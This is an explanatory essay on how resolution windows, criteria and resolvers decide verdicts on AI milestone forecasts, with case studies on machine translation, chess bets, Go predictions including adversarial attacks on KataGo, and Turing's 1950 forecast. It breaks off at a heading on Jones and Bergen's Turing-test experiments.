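# How resolution windows change the verdict on AI milestone forecasts

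## What a milestone forecast must state before it can be graded

A milestone forecast is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do some named thing, with or without a date attached. People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2018 the research project AI Impacts put the number of public predictions about human-level AI alone at around 1,300. Commentators use old forecasts as evidence that AI researchers are too excitable or that sceptics always lose, which requires grading the forecasts. To be graded, a forecast needs a resolution window, which is the period within which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right. It also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, but forecasters often supply neither the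 window nor the criteria.

Take an invented forecast from January 2022: "AI will soon translate as well as a professional." Two graders look at it in December 2026.

Grader A marks the forecast right, based on the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where annotators mark the errors in competing machine translations and in human reference translations of the same texts. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compares the rankings across three years. For English to German, the only language pair in all three, a human translation came first in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the two human translations came sixth and ninth out of 19, and the best machine also beat the human in the other two pairs. The organisers deliberately picked harder texts for 2025, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human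 translations still reached the winning cluster (the top group, whose members the ratings cannot reliably separate) in only six of 15 language pairs.

Grader B thinks a professional should be able to translate awkward sentences reliably. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples, in 109 languages, that most leading systems get wrong, each with rules describing the mistake to look for. For example, three leading systems translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses", although the record implies that the nurses are men. On the evaluation set, the best of 29 models passed about 42% of the examples, while the human translations passed nearly all. Grader B therefore marks the forecast wrong, or at best premature.

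Both graders are being fair, but both rely on biased evidence. Grader B's benchmark favors human translators, because contributors chose examples that machines had failed and could include an example only if its human translation passed. When Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 fluent annotators to rate a sample without seeing the rules, the human translations scored 81 out of 100 and the best model scored 77. With the rules visible, the scores were 91 and 68. Grader A's standard favors machines. Kim and colleagues found marked errors in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair, so a system can outrank that translator without matching a good one.

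Grader A's verdict also depends on what "soon" means. If it means two years, the forecast failed, because the human translation still ranked first for English to German when the window closed at the end of 2023. The forecast succeeded if the window is one year longer.

### The five parts of a gradable forecast

The two graders disagree because the forecaster left parts of the forecast unspecified. A forecaster who wants a definite verdict has to specify five things: the task and its threshold, the scope, what "arrived" means, the window, and the resolver.

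A milestone forecast must state the task and the threshold for success. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found many old long-range forecasts too vague to judge. He cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which gives clear dates but no accuracy threshold for "reliable". Another 1964 forecast, of a central data storage facility with "wide access", came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

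The standard of comparison must also remain available until the deadline. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had post-edited or that software had selected and reviewed. Someone who predicted in 2024 that machines would "beat the human reference at WMT in 2026" would now struggle to find an independent human translation to compare them with.

**Scope.** A forecast must state whether the capability has to exist in one laboratory, in one country or all over the world. A translation forecast must also state which languages it covers. Grader A's 2024 evidence covers three language pairs, while Grader B's benchmark covers 109 languages, some with very little text for a model to learn from.

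A milestone forecast must state which sense of "arrived" it uses. A capability is *feasible* when a laboratory could produce it, *demonstrated* when someone has publicly done it, and *deployed* when it is in ordinary use. These stages can be years apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about feasibility. They called a task feasible if a laboratory with top-tier resources could get it working in less than a year, whether or not any such laboratory would want to. For broader questions, they added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

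Feasibility is close to what people usually want to know about a technology, but it is hard to grade because a task can become feasible without anything visible happening. If no laboratory builds the system, the grader has to guess whether one could have. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they followed up an earlier survey that had used the feasibility wording. In their own 2019 survey, they asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" so that a grader could judge it more objectively. But the change made the two surveys harder to compare, because a later date in the new one could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, or only that they expected a delay between when a lab could do something and when it did.

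Even a phrase that sounds like deployment can refer to several events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For Waymo, a driverless taxi company, "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these happen months apart.

A forecast must state when its window opens as well as when it closes. Most forecasters leave the opening date implicit and count from when they make the forecast. Dates come in many forms, which are discussed below.

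**Resolver.** The resolver is the person, panel or platform that declares the outcome. The choice of resolver hardly matters for a chess match, but it can matter more than the wording for a judgement such as "as well as a professional". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question that specifies all five parts. It asks about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system must also be commercially available, which is stricter than requiring a demonstration but looser than requiring ordinary use, since a product can be on sale without many buyers. The window closes in 2100, and the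 milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panelists agree that it has been. The drawback is that respondents are forecasting what a panel will say, and a panel can be slow or mistaken.

The guidelines *'Operationalizable' questions* offer a quick check of whether a forecast can be graded, borrowed from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments: could a genuine clairvoyant give a definite answer to the question? Even a clairvoyant who could see every translation produced in 2030 couldn't grade a forecast about translation that didn't specify which translations counted.

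### What each form of date lets a grader conclude

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI predictions, notes that Simon gave no explicit timeline. If such machines appear, a grader can mark the forecast right, but without a deadline no grader can ever mark it wrong, because a defender can always answer "not yet". A sceptic's forecast that AI will *never* do something has the opposite problem, because it can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right.

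A date can be so loose that the forecast is no easier to grade than one with no date. In 1981 Marvin Minsky, another founder, quoted his colleague John McCarthy's view that a truly intelligent machine might take "four to 400 years". Counted from 1981, that window closes around 2381. Minsky's own 1967 phrase, "within a generation", is tighter, but graders can still disagree about whether a generation lasts twenty years or thirty-five.

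A forecast needs a firm deadline so that it can be graded either right or wrong. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do, so the window closed in 1980. Grading such a forecast before its deadline introduces early-grading bias, because the forecast can come true at any time in the window but can fail only at the end. Graders also need to check what the forecaster said and meant before they check the outcome. Muehlhauser points out that, in context, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service, so it is not clear that he was predicting human-level AI at all. Another well-known quotation, in which Minsky gives "three to eight years" for a machine with average human intelligence, comes from a 1970 magazine article, and Minsky denied having said it.

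The mathematician I. J. Good is a convenient specimen, because he forecast roughly the same event in three different forms within a decade:

- In 1962 he gave a single year, 1978, for an explosive development in machine intelligence. A bare year is ambiguous. It could mean "in 1978", "by 1978" or "1978 is the middle of my guesses". On the first two readings Good was wrong by 1979.
- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond the cleverest human, would be built within the twentieth century. None was. But someone who puts the chance at 55% also puts the chance of failure at 45%, so this outcome counts against Good without refuting him.
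- In 1970 he gave a range, "c. 1994 ± 10". That sets a window from 1984 to 2004, and he missed it.

A forecast that gives a range can be wrong in either direction. If someone says "three to six months" and the event happens after one month, the forecast was too pessimistic, although most people would remember it as a success.

Surveys usually report a median date, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. One early or late arrival cannot refute a median, for the same reason that it cannot refute Good's "more probable than not". The median also depends on how the question is asked. A fixed-year question asks how likely the event is by year Y, while a fixed-probability question asks by what year it is P% likely. Grace and colleagues gave each form to half of their respondents. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was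 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, and gave the two equal weight.

A forecast preserves more information if it gives a full distribution, meaning a probability for every date. In practice, surveyors ask for three points, such as the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, and fit a smooth curve through them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns a high probability to an event happening by July 7, when it actually happens on July 14. The forecast does badly if judged only on July 7, but a full distribution also includes a probability for July 14, which a grader can credit. The curves used in both surveys always rise to 100% eventually, so they can't represent the possibility that the event never happens.

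The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allowed for the possibility that the milestone would not be reached this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise general AI before 2100 and, *if* that happened, a median year of 2050. If both answers came from one person, that person's unconditional chance of recognition by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The date with an unconditional 50% chance would be later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A grader who overlooks the "if" would mistake 2050 for the experts' unconditional median.

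The form of the date alone can settle the verdict. Suppose that several people make forecasts about translation in 2024, and that everyone agrees the milestone arrives in mid-2029:

| What the forecaster said in 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "One day" | Right |
| "In 2027" | Wrong, two years too early |
| "By 2030" | Right |
| "Between 2025 and 2028" | Wrong, by about six months |
| "My median is 2027" | Too early, but not refuted |
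| "70% by the end of 2028" | The less likely outcome happened, which counts against the forecaster in part |
| "10% by 2025, 50% by 2027, 90% by 2034" | Arrived after the median, well inside the expected spread |

### Scoring probabilities

To measure "in part", graders commonly use the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets the same score whatever the world does:

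Event happens: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25  
Event does not happen: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

A forecaster has to score below 0.25 to show any knowledge. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Some publications use Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" and therefore doubles every figure. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015 used that version, so a 0.25 there is equivalent to 0.125 on the scale used here.

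Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Collect all the occasions on which someone said 70%, and count:

Seven of ten events happen: 70% stated, 70% observed, no gap  
Four of ten events happen: 70% stated, 40% observed, a gap of 30 points

Muehlhauser points out that you can look impressively calibrated without any insight by giving 50% to the toss of a fair coin. Calibration also takes many forecasts to establish. Even a perfectly calibrated person will see six or fewer of ten 70% events come true about a third of the time, and most people who make AI milestone forecasts never make ten. If a forecaster gave no probabilities, neither calibration nor insight can be measured. Having half of their predictions come true would be a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a very poor one if they were 90% sure.

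### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after the forecast was made. People usually complain about tightening, which makes the criterion harder to meet. Suppose the translation forecaster had named the 2024 WMT ranking as the test, and a grader who sees that machines won now demands a pass on the Last Translation Benchmark. Building a harder test is good science, and Kocmi and colleagues chose harder texts because systems had improved so much, but the grader should not apply the new test to the old forecast.

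Loosening a forecast's criteria attracts less attention than tightening them. Zouhar and colleagues mention a claim that machine translation has reached "layman human parity" in widely used languages. That may well be true, but a grader who accepts parity with laymen in place of parity with professionals has loosened the original forecast's criteria.

Tightening the criteria hurts a forecaster who said that AI would reach the milestone by 2025 and helps one who said that it would not. Loosening them does the reverse. Either change counts as moving the goalposts only if the forecast set a fixed bar. Graders A and B have not moved the goalposts, because the forecaster who said "soon" and "as well as a professional" never set a fixed date or standard.

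## Chess and Go: clear events, unclear deadlines

Forecasts about board games are much easier to grade than forecasts about translation, because a match has a winner, a score and a date. People who grade old chess and Go forecasts rarely disagree about what happened, but they do disagree about when the window closed and which match should count.

### Chess: two ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published four predictions about computers in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) reproduces the first: "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They added the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition." In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

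The window's opening date is slightly unclear. In an email exchange preserved as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon said that he and Newell had made the forecast at a 1957 meeting. The ten years therefore ended in 1967 or 1968, depending on whether a grader counts from the talk or from the article. The difference hardly matters because the forecast missed by about 29 years.

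The condition about the rules would have helped Simon and Newell only if a computer had been good enough to deserve a place in the competition by their deadline, and none was. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes the Scottish champion David Levy, who later wrote that until 1977 he saw no point in playing a formal match against any program. The condition matters more for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. As Sullivan points out, that match was not for an officially recognized title, so a literal reader could say that no computer has ever been world champion. Accepting a win over Kasparov seems closer to what Simon and Newell meant, but they missed the deadline on either reading.

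Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in the same 1998 exchange, and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who knew the program behind the forecast and laughed at it. The expert was right to doubt the ten-year deadline, although a computer did eventually succeed, as Simon expected. Simon and Newell chose to include that deadline, so a grader can't ignore it just because the event happened later.

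*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) traces the second forecast to a party at an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, where Levy beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy split the other side of the bet with their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, the bet was about a tournament match, and two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later joined McCarthy's side.

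Levy played the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto, starting on 26 August 1978. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, to win the match 3½–1½. The match ran into September, slightly past the tenth anniversary of the bet, which might have caused an argument if the program had won. Three of the four losers paid promptly. Levy wrote in 1979 that Kozdrowicki had not paid, despite several calls and letters.

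A grader could have reached these verdicts at three different times:

| Year of grading | Simon and Newell: world champion within ten years | McCarthy: a program beats Levy within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Wrong, as the window has closed | No verdict, as the window has just opened |
| 1978 | Still wrong, with no program near the title | Wrong, as Levy has won the match |
| 1997 | Wrong on the date, with the event about 29 years late | Still wrong, though Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989, 11 years late |

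Both predicted events eventually happened, but later than forecast. Simon could still call his forecast a success because nobody had agreed in advance how to settle it. McCarthy paid because he had agreed to a match and a stake.

Levy's smaller bets show how much the verdict depends on when a window opens. In 1974 he bet a team of programmers $100 that within a year they could not make a computer correctly play the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. They paid him the next year, admitting that they had not even been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, and named a chess grandmaster as arbiter. Levy lost that bet about a year later and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch.

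Levy also made one very accurate forecast. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls a 1986 article in which he named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning world champion. His record on Go was much worse.

### What people predicted about Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess, so a program can't search far ahead by trying every continuation. Go players also find it hard to explain why a position is good, which left programmers with few rules to write down.

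Two months after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson of the *New York Times* asked Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, about the future of Go. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Hut replied, "maybe even longer." Strictly speaking, "may be" and "maybe" made the forecast impossible to refute, but when Johnson wrote to him again in 2016, Hut admitted that he "was way off, clearly, with my prediction". His answer appeared in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

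An estimate from 2006 put the date even later. In the Taipei Times (2006), Bob Myers, who ran a Go website, calculated how much more computing power Go would need than chess if a program played it by the same brute-force method. The newspaper printed the factor as 1,027, but this must be 10²⁷ with the formatting lost, because only the larger number leads to his conclusion. With computing power doubling every 18 months:

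10²⁷ ≈ 2⁹⁰, so Go needs about 90 doublings  
90 × 1.5 years = 135 years, which gives a date around 2141

Myers predicted that a computer "using these techniques" would win "sometime in the 22nd century". The program that eventually won used different techniques, so his forecast remains untested, although people could cite it as a big miss.

The Association for Computing Machinery held a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, with 33 winners of its Turing Award due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked the audience when computers would beat people at Go. He started at 90 years and counted down in tens, and people raised their hands. Only one man raised his hand for "less than 10 years", and others laughed. The story often appears as a poll in which the world's leading computer scientists got the answer wrong, but it was a show of hands from a mixed audience, and many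 people did not vote at all. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had also just warned the room that his colleagues had been far too optimistic about chess in about 1980. (His own guess for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late.)

The question was also ambiguous. A fair number of people raised their hands at "10 years". They were right if they meant "within ten years", but if they meant "about ten years from now", they were predicting 2022 and were too pessimistic.

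Other forecasters looked at how fast programs were improving. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and found that computers would overtake the best humans in four years. A similar calculation is possible with Go's handicap system, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones measures the gap. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades. By June 2012 a program called Zen was less than five stones behind the best humans:

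5 stones ÷ 1 stone a year = 5 years, which gives mid-2017

The ratings are uncertain by a stone or two, so the date could shift by a year or two in either direction. This calculation also deserves less credit than Yamashita's because it was made after the event. Another person looking back at the same record thought a straight-line extrapolation would have given about 2021.

Other specialists expected a longer wait. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, suggested in *Wired* in 2014 that it would take ten years. Levy had been telling people that computers would not reach world champion level until "2035 or thereabouts". But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most.

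### Three arrival dates

*Computer Go* lists three matches that a grader could treat as the arrival of the milestone, all played by AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In May 2017, it won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then ranked first.

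The table gives the gap between each forecast date and each match, rounded to whole years. A date given only as a year is treated as the middle of that year. A plus sign means that the forecast date fell after the match (too pessimistic), and a minus sign means that it fell before (too optimistic).

| Forecast | Implied date | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Ke Jie, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
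| Hut, 1997: "a hundred years" | 2097 | +82 | +81 | +80 |
| Levy, before 2016: "2035 or thereabouts" | 2035 | +20 | +19 | +18 |
| Coulom, 2014: ten years | 2024 | +9 | +8 | +7 |
| 2012 audience, "10 years" read as "in ten years" | 2022 | +7 | +6 | +5 |
| 2012 audience, "10 years" read as "within ten years" | By June 2022 | Right | Right | Right |
| Bowling, 2015: five years at most | By early 2020 | Right | Right | Right |
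| Zen's rate of progress, calculated afterwards | Mid-2017 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Yamashita, 2011: four years | 2015 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The choice of match barely affects the verdict on Hut or Levy, but it matters a great deal for the forecasters who were nearly right. Of the forecasts that gave a date, Yamashita's is the best if the Fan Hui match counts, and the calculation from Zen's progress is the best if the grader waits for the Ke Jie match.

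The Fan Hui match is probably the wrong test of Yamashita's forecast, which was about when programs would overtake the best humans. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Stuart Russell called Fan Hui an excellent player but said that the world champion was considerably stronger. His colleague Bart Selman considered Deep Blue's win still the stronger result in absolute performance, because it had beaten the best human. Fan Hui also won two of the five faster, informal games he played against AlphaGo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the start of superhuman play to the Ke Jie match. By that standard, Yamashita's forecast was about two years too early, which is still very good.

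AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until late January 2016. A forecast of "by the end of 2015" would be right if it required only that the capability exist, but wrong if it required a public demonstration.

### Did Go fall "a decade early"?

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, repeats the usual description of AlphaGo's victory over Lee, that it came "a decade before many experts thought possible." Coulom's forecast roughly supports this, and Levy had expected to wait almost two decades longer. Conn quotes Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, who said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go "in the next decade". But Krakovna was speaking after DeepMind had announced the Fan Hui result, and she was describing what other people had thought. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on Go rigorously before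 the match, so it is hard to check how many of them held this view.

Some experts did expect it sooner. Besides Bowling, game AI researchers at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. People who followed the trend predicted dates between 2015 and about 2021. The Go milestone therefore came about a decade earlier than some prominent specialists expected, but roughly when anyone who had measured the programs' progress would have expected it.

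The trend did not allow for a much larger project, though. Most Go programs came from individuals or very small teams. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Levy said he had been wrong because he had not allowed for Hassabis deciding to work on Go. Yamashita's date was slightly too early, even though a trend based on small projects might be expected to give a date that was too late. Progress slowed after he made his forecast, and then neural networks brought a burst of improvement, including at Facebook, shortly before AlphaGo appeared.

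People also argued about what the victory proved. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that after Deep Blue's win, critics said chess had been relatively easy and Go was the true test. Johnson wrote in 1997 that a computer victory at Go would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing." In 2016 he said that this no longer seemed so true. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objected that AlphaGo needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people pick up from a few. Her objection is close to a separate milestone in the 2016 expert survey. Johnson openly changed his mind about what the event meant, which is reasonable, whereas denying that the computer had really beaten a champion would have been moving the goalposts.

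### Are Go programs superhuman?

In 2022 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that he used a weakness researchers had found by training another program to look for it.

The training method comes from Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They had their program, the adversary, play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo to learn how to make it blunder. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it learned to exploit a flaw in KataGo, which tends to treat a large group of stones joined in a ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Strong human players can learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it also works on several other leading programs.

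The results depend on how much KataGo searches before it moves, which researchers count in "visits" to possible positions. With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level, KataGo lost 973 of 1,000 games. Its developer, David Wu, then added ring positions to its training. Wang and colleagues report that the original adversary lost all 400 games against a May 2023 version trained this way and using 600 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version, even at 4,096 visits.

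Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's extra training on positions from known attacks. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. New adversaries beat all three:

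| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo December 2023, extra training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo December 2023, extra training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, extra training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
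| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 42% in the table comes from a different adversary than the 81% and 4%, which is why the rate rises again with more search. The 91% comes from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring attack.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported win rates of 91%, 81% and 78% for the three defences. The figures are correct, but the first two come from games in which KataGo searched far less than it could have. More search helped considerably, especially after the nine rounds of training, but did not remove the weakness.

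People disagree about what to call such a program. A blog post about the first attack was titled *Go has been un-solved* until readers objected that "solved" has a precise mathematical meaning when applied to games. The author renamed it *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu preferred "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording seems the clearest because it matches what each kind of evidence measures.

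The weakness remained a topic in the literature at the end of 2025. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still described KataGo as a state-of-the-art program and cited the attacks as a known problem.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the most important condition. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. He lost the first game and won the others by 4½ and 11½ points.

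Shin's win was still impressive. KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals, and people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for him, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) explains. He won by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead, not by using the ring trick. But his need for a handicap confirms how far ahead the programs are in ordinary play. Zen needed four stones to beat one of the world's best players in March 2012, whereas by 2026 the best human needed two stones to beat KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

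Neither the adversarial attacks nor Shin's victory changes the verdict on a forecast about beating champions. Hut's forecast was about a computer that "beats humans at Go", and Levy's was about world champion level. AlphaGo met both descriptions by beating Lee and Ke without a handicap. A grader who now required a program to withstand every possible trick would be tightening the criteria after the event. Hut's hundred-year forecast would then stay open for another seven decades, even though he conceded in 2016.

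The verdict does change for forecasts with a stricter threshold. A 2017 prediction that no human would ever again win an even game against a leading program would have been proven wrong by 2022. The verdict on Yamashita's forecast depends on what "overtake" means. If it means playing better on average, he was at most two years too early. If it means having no weakness that a person could exploit, programs still had not overtaken humans in 2024, nine years after the date he predicted.

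## The Turing test: Turing's forecast of 1950 and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, has no official version. Chess and Go had rules and champions long before anyone forecast that a computer would win, but anyone can hold a Turing test and choose the time limit, judges and pass mark. Two people can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether AI has passed.

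### What Turing predicted

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, while the computer may use any trick. In an introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of a computer that responds to a hard multiplication with a long pause and a plausible wrong answer.

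Turing then predicted that "in about fifty years' time it will be possible to programme computers" to play this game so well that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's 1950 forecast is better than most of those about Go. It gives a threshold, a time limit for the questioning, a type of judge and a window that closes around 2000. However, it doesn't name a resolver, and the word "possible" makes it a forecast about feasibility rather than a public demonstration.

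Turing also specified the computer, which would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹. He counted storage in binary digits, so this comes to 125 megabytes, which an ordinary home computer had by 2000. The language models that later did well at the game are far bigger. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which usually take up 16 bits each:

405 billion × 16 bits ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or about 6,500 times Turing's figure

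A strict grader could say that a model of this size doesn't satisfy the forecast. It seems fairer to treat the storage figure as Turing's estimate of what playing the imitation game would require. He was right about the hardware people would have, but badly underestimated how much of it successful language models would use.

In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast was wrong in 2000 and is still wrong in 2026, because anyone who says that a machine thinks should still expect disagreement. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes several camps. Some people believe that language models have passed the Turing test and therefore show signs of thinking. Others accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that any model has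 passed.

Turing gave a much later date for a harder version of the game. On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a radio discussion between him and three other academics, published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). One of them, the mathematician Max Newman, suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years.

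The two estimates are compatible, because fooling an average person three times in ten during a five-minute chat is much easier than withstanding unrestricted questioning. The 1950 forecast has a deadline, so it fails if no machine succeeds by then. The estimate of "at least 100 years" means "not before 2052", so an early success would refute it, but nobody can confirm it until 2052.

### Grading the forecast in 2000 and 2014

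By 2000, no program had publicly met Turing's threshold. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, offered a silver medal for one that could pass as a person in text, but its organisers never awarded it. A grader who requires a public demonstration should therefore mark the forecast wrong. The word "about" in the forecast might extend the window by a few years, but the verdict would be the same because no program publicly met the threshold in those years either.

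In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who spoke English as a second language. At an event at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) in five-minute text conversations that it was human. The organisers said a computer passes if judges mistake it for a person more than 30% of the time.

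The 30% figure comes from Turing's forecast that the interrogator would be right at most 70% of the time, and therefore wrong at least 30% of the time. Turing was predicting how well computers would do by about 2000, and he did not say that 30% would count as passing. His standard compared two versions of the game. In the first, a man pretends to be a woman. Turing then asked whether an interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" when a computer takes the man's place. Copeland points out that people often overlook the role of the first version, which is to provide the score the computer has to match.

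Nobody at the Royal Society measured how often a man pretending to be a woman fools interrogators, so Goostman's 33% can't be compared with Turing's standard. If a man can fool them in nearly half of the games, which seems plausible after only five minutes, Goostman fell well short.

The organisers had therefore loosened the criteria for the Turing test. Their 30% threshold is still the right one for judging Turing's *forecast*, though, and Goostman barely passed it. The program fooled ten of the 30 judges, the minimum needed because the organisers required more than 30%. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 19% and 51%. At a similar event in 2012, the same program had scored 29%.

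Critics also objected to the character, because a foreign teenager has an excuse for odd grammar and gaps in knowledge. This objection carries less weight in grading, because Turing allowed the computer to deceive and never said it had to imitate an educated adult. But the character does make the result less impressive, since many questions that would normally expose a machine no longer do.

Goostman's programmers began work on it in 2001, and it relied on scripted replies that didn't need the hardware of 2014. A defender of Turing could therefore argue that a determined team might have reached 30% by about 2000, so that it was "possible" on time even though nobody had done it. This reading is defensible, but no one can test it. The same problem led Zhang and colleagues to ask when a milestone would be made public.

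### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced much better evidence in experiments at the University of California San Diego. They released their results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026 with a longer replication.

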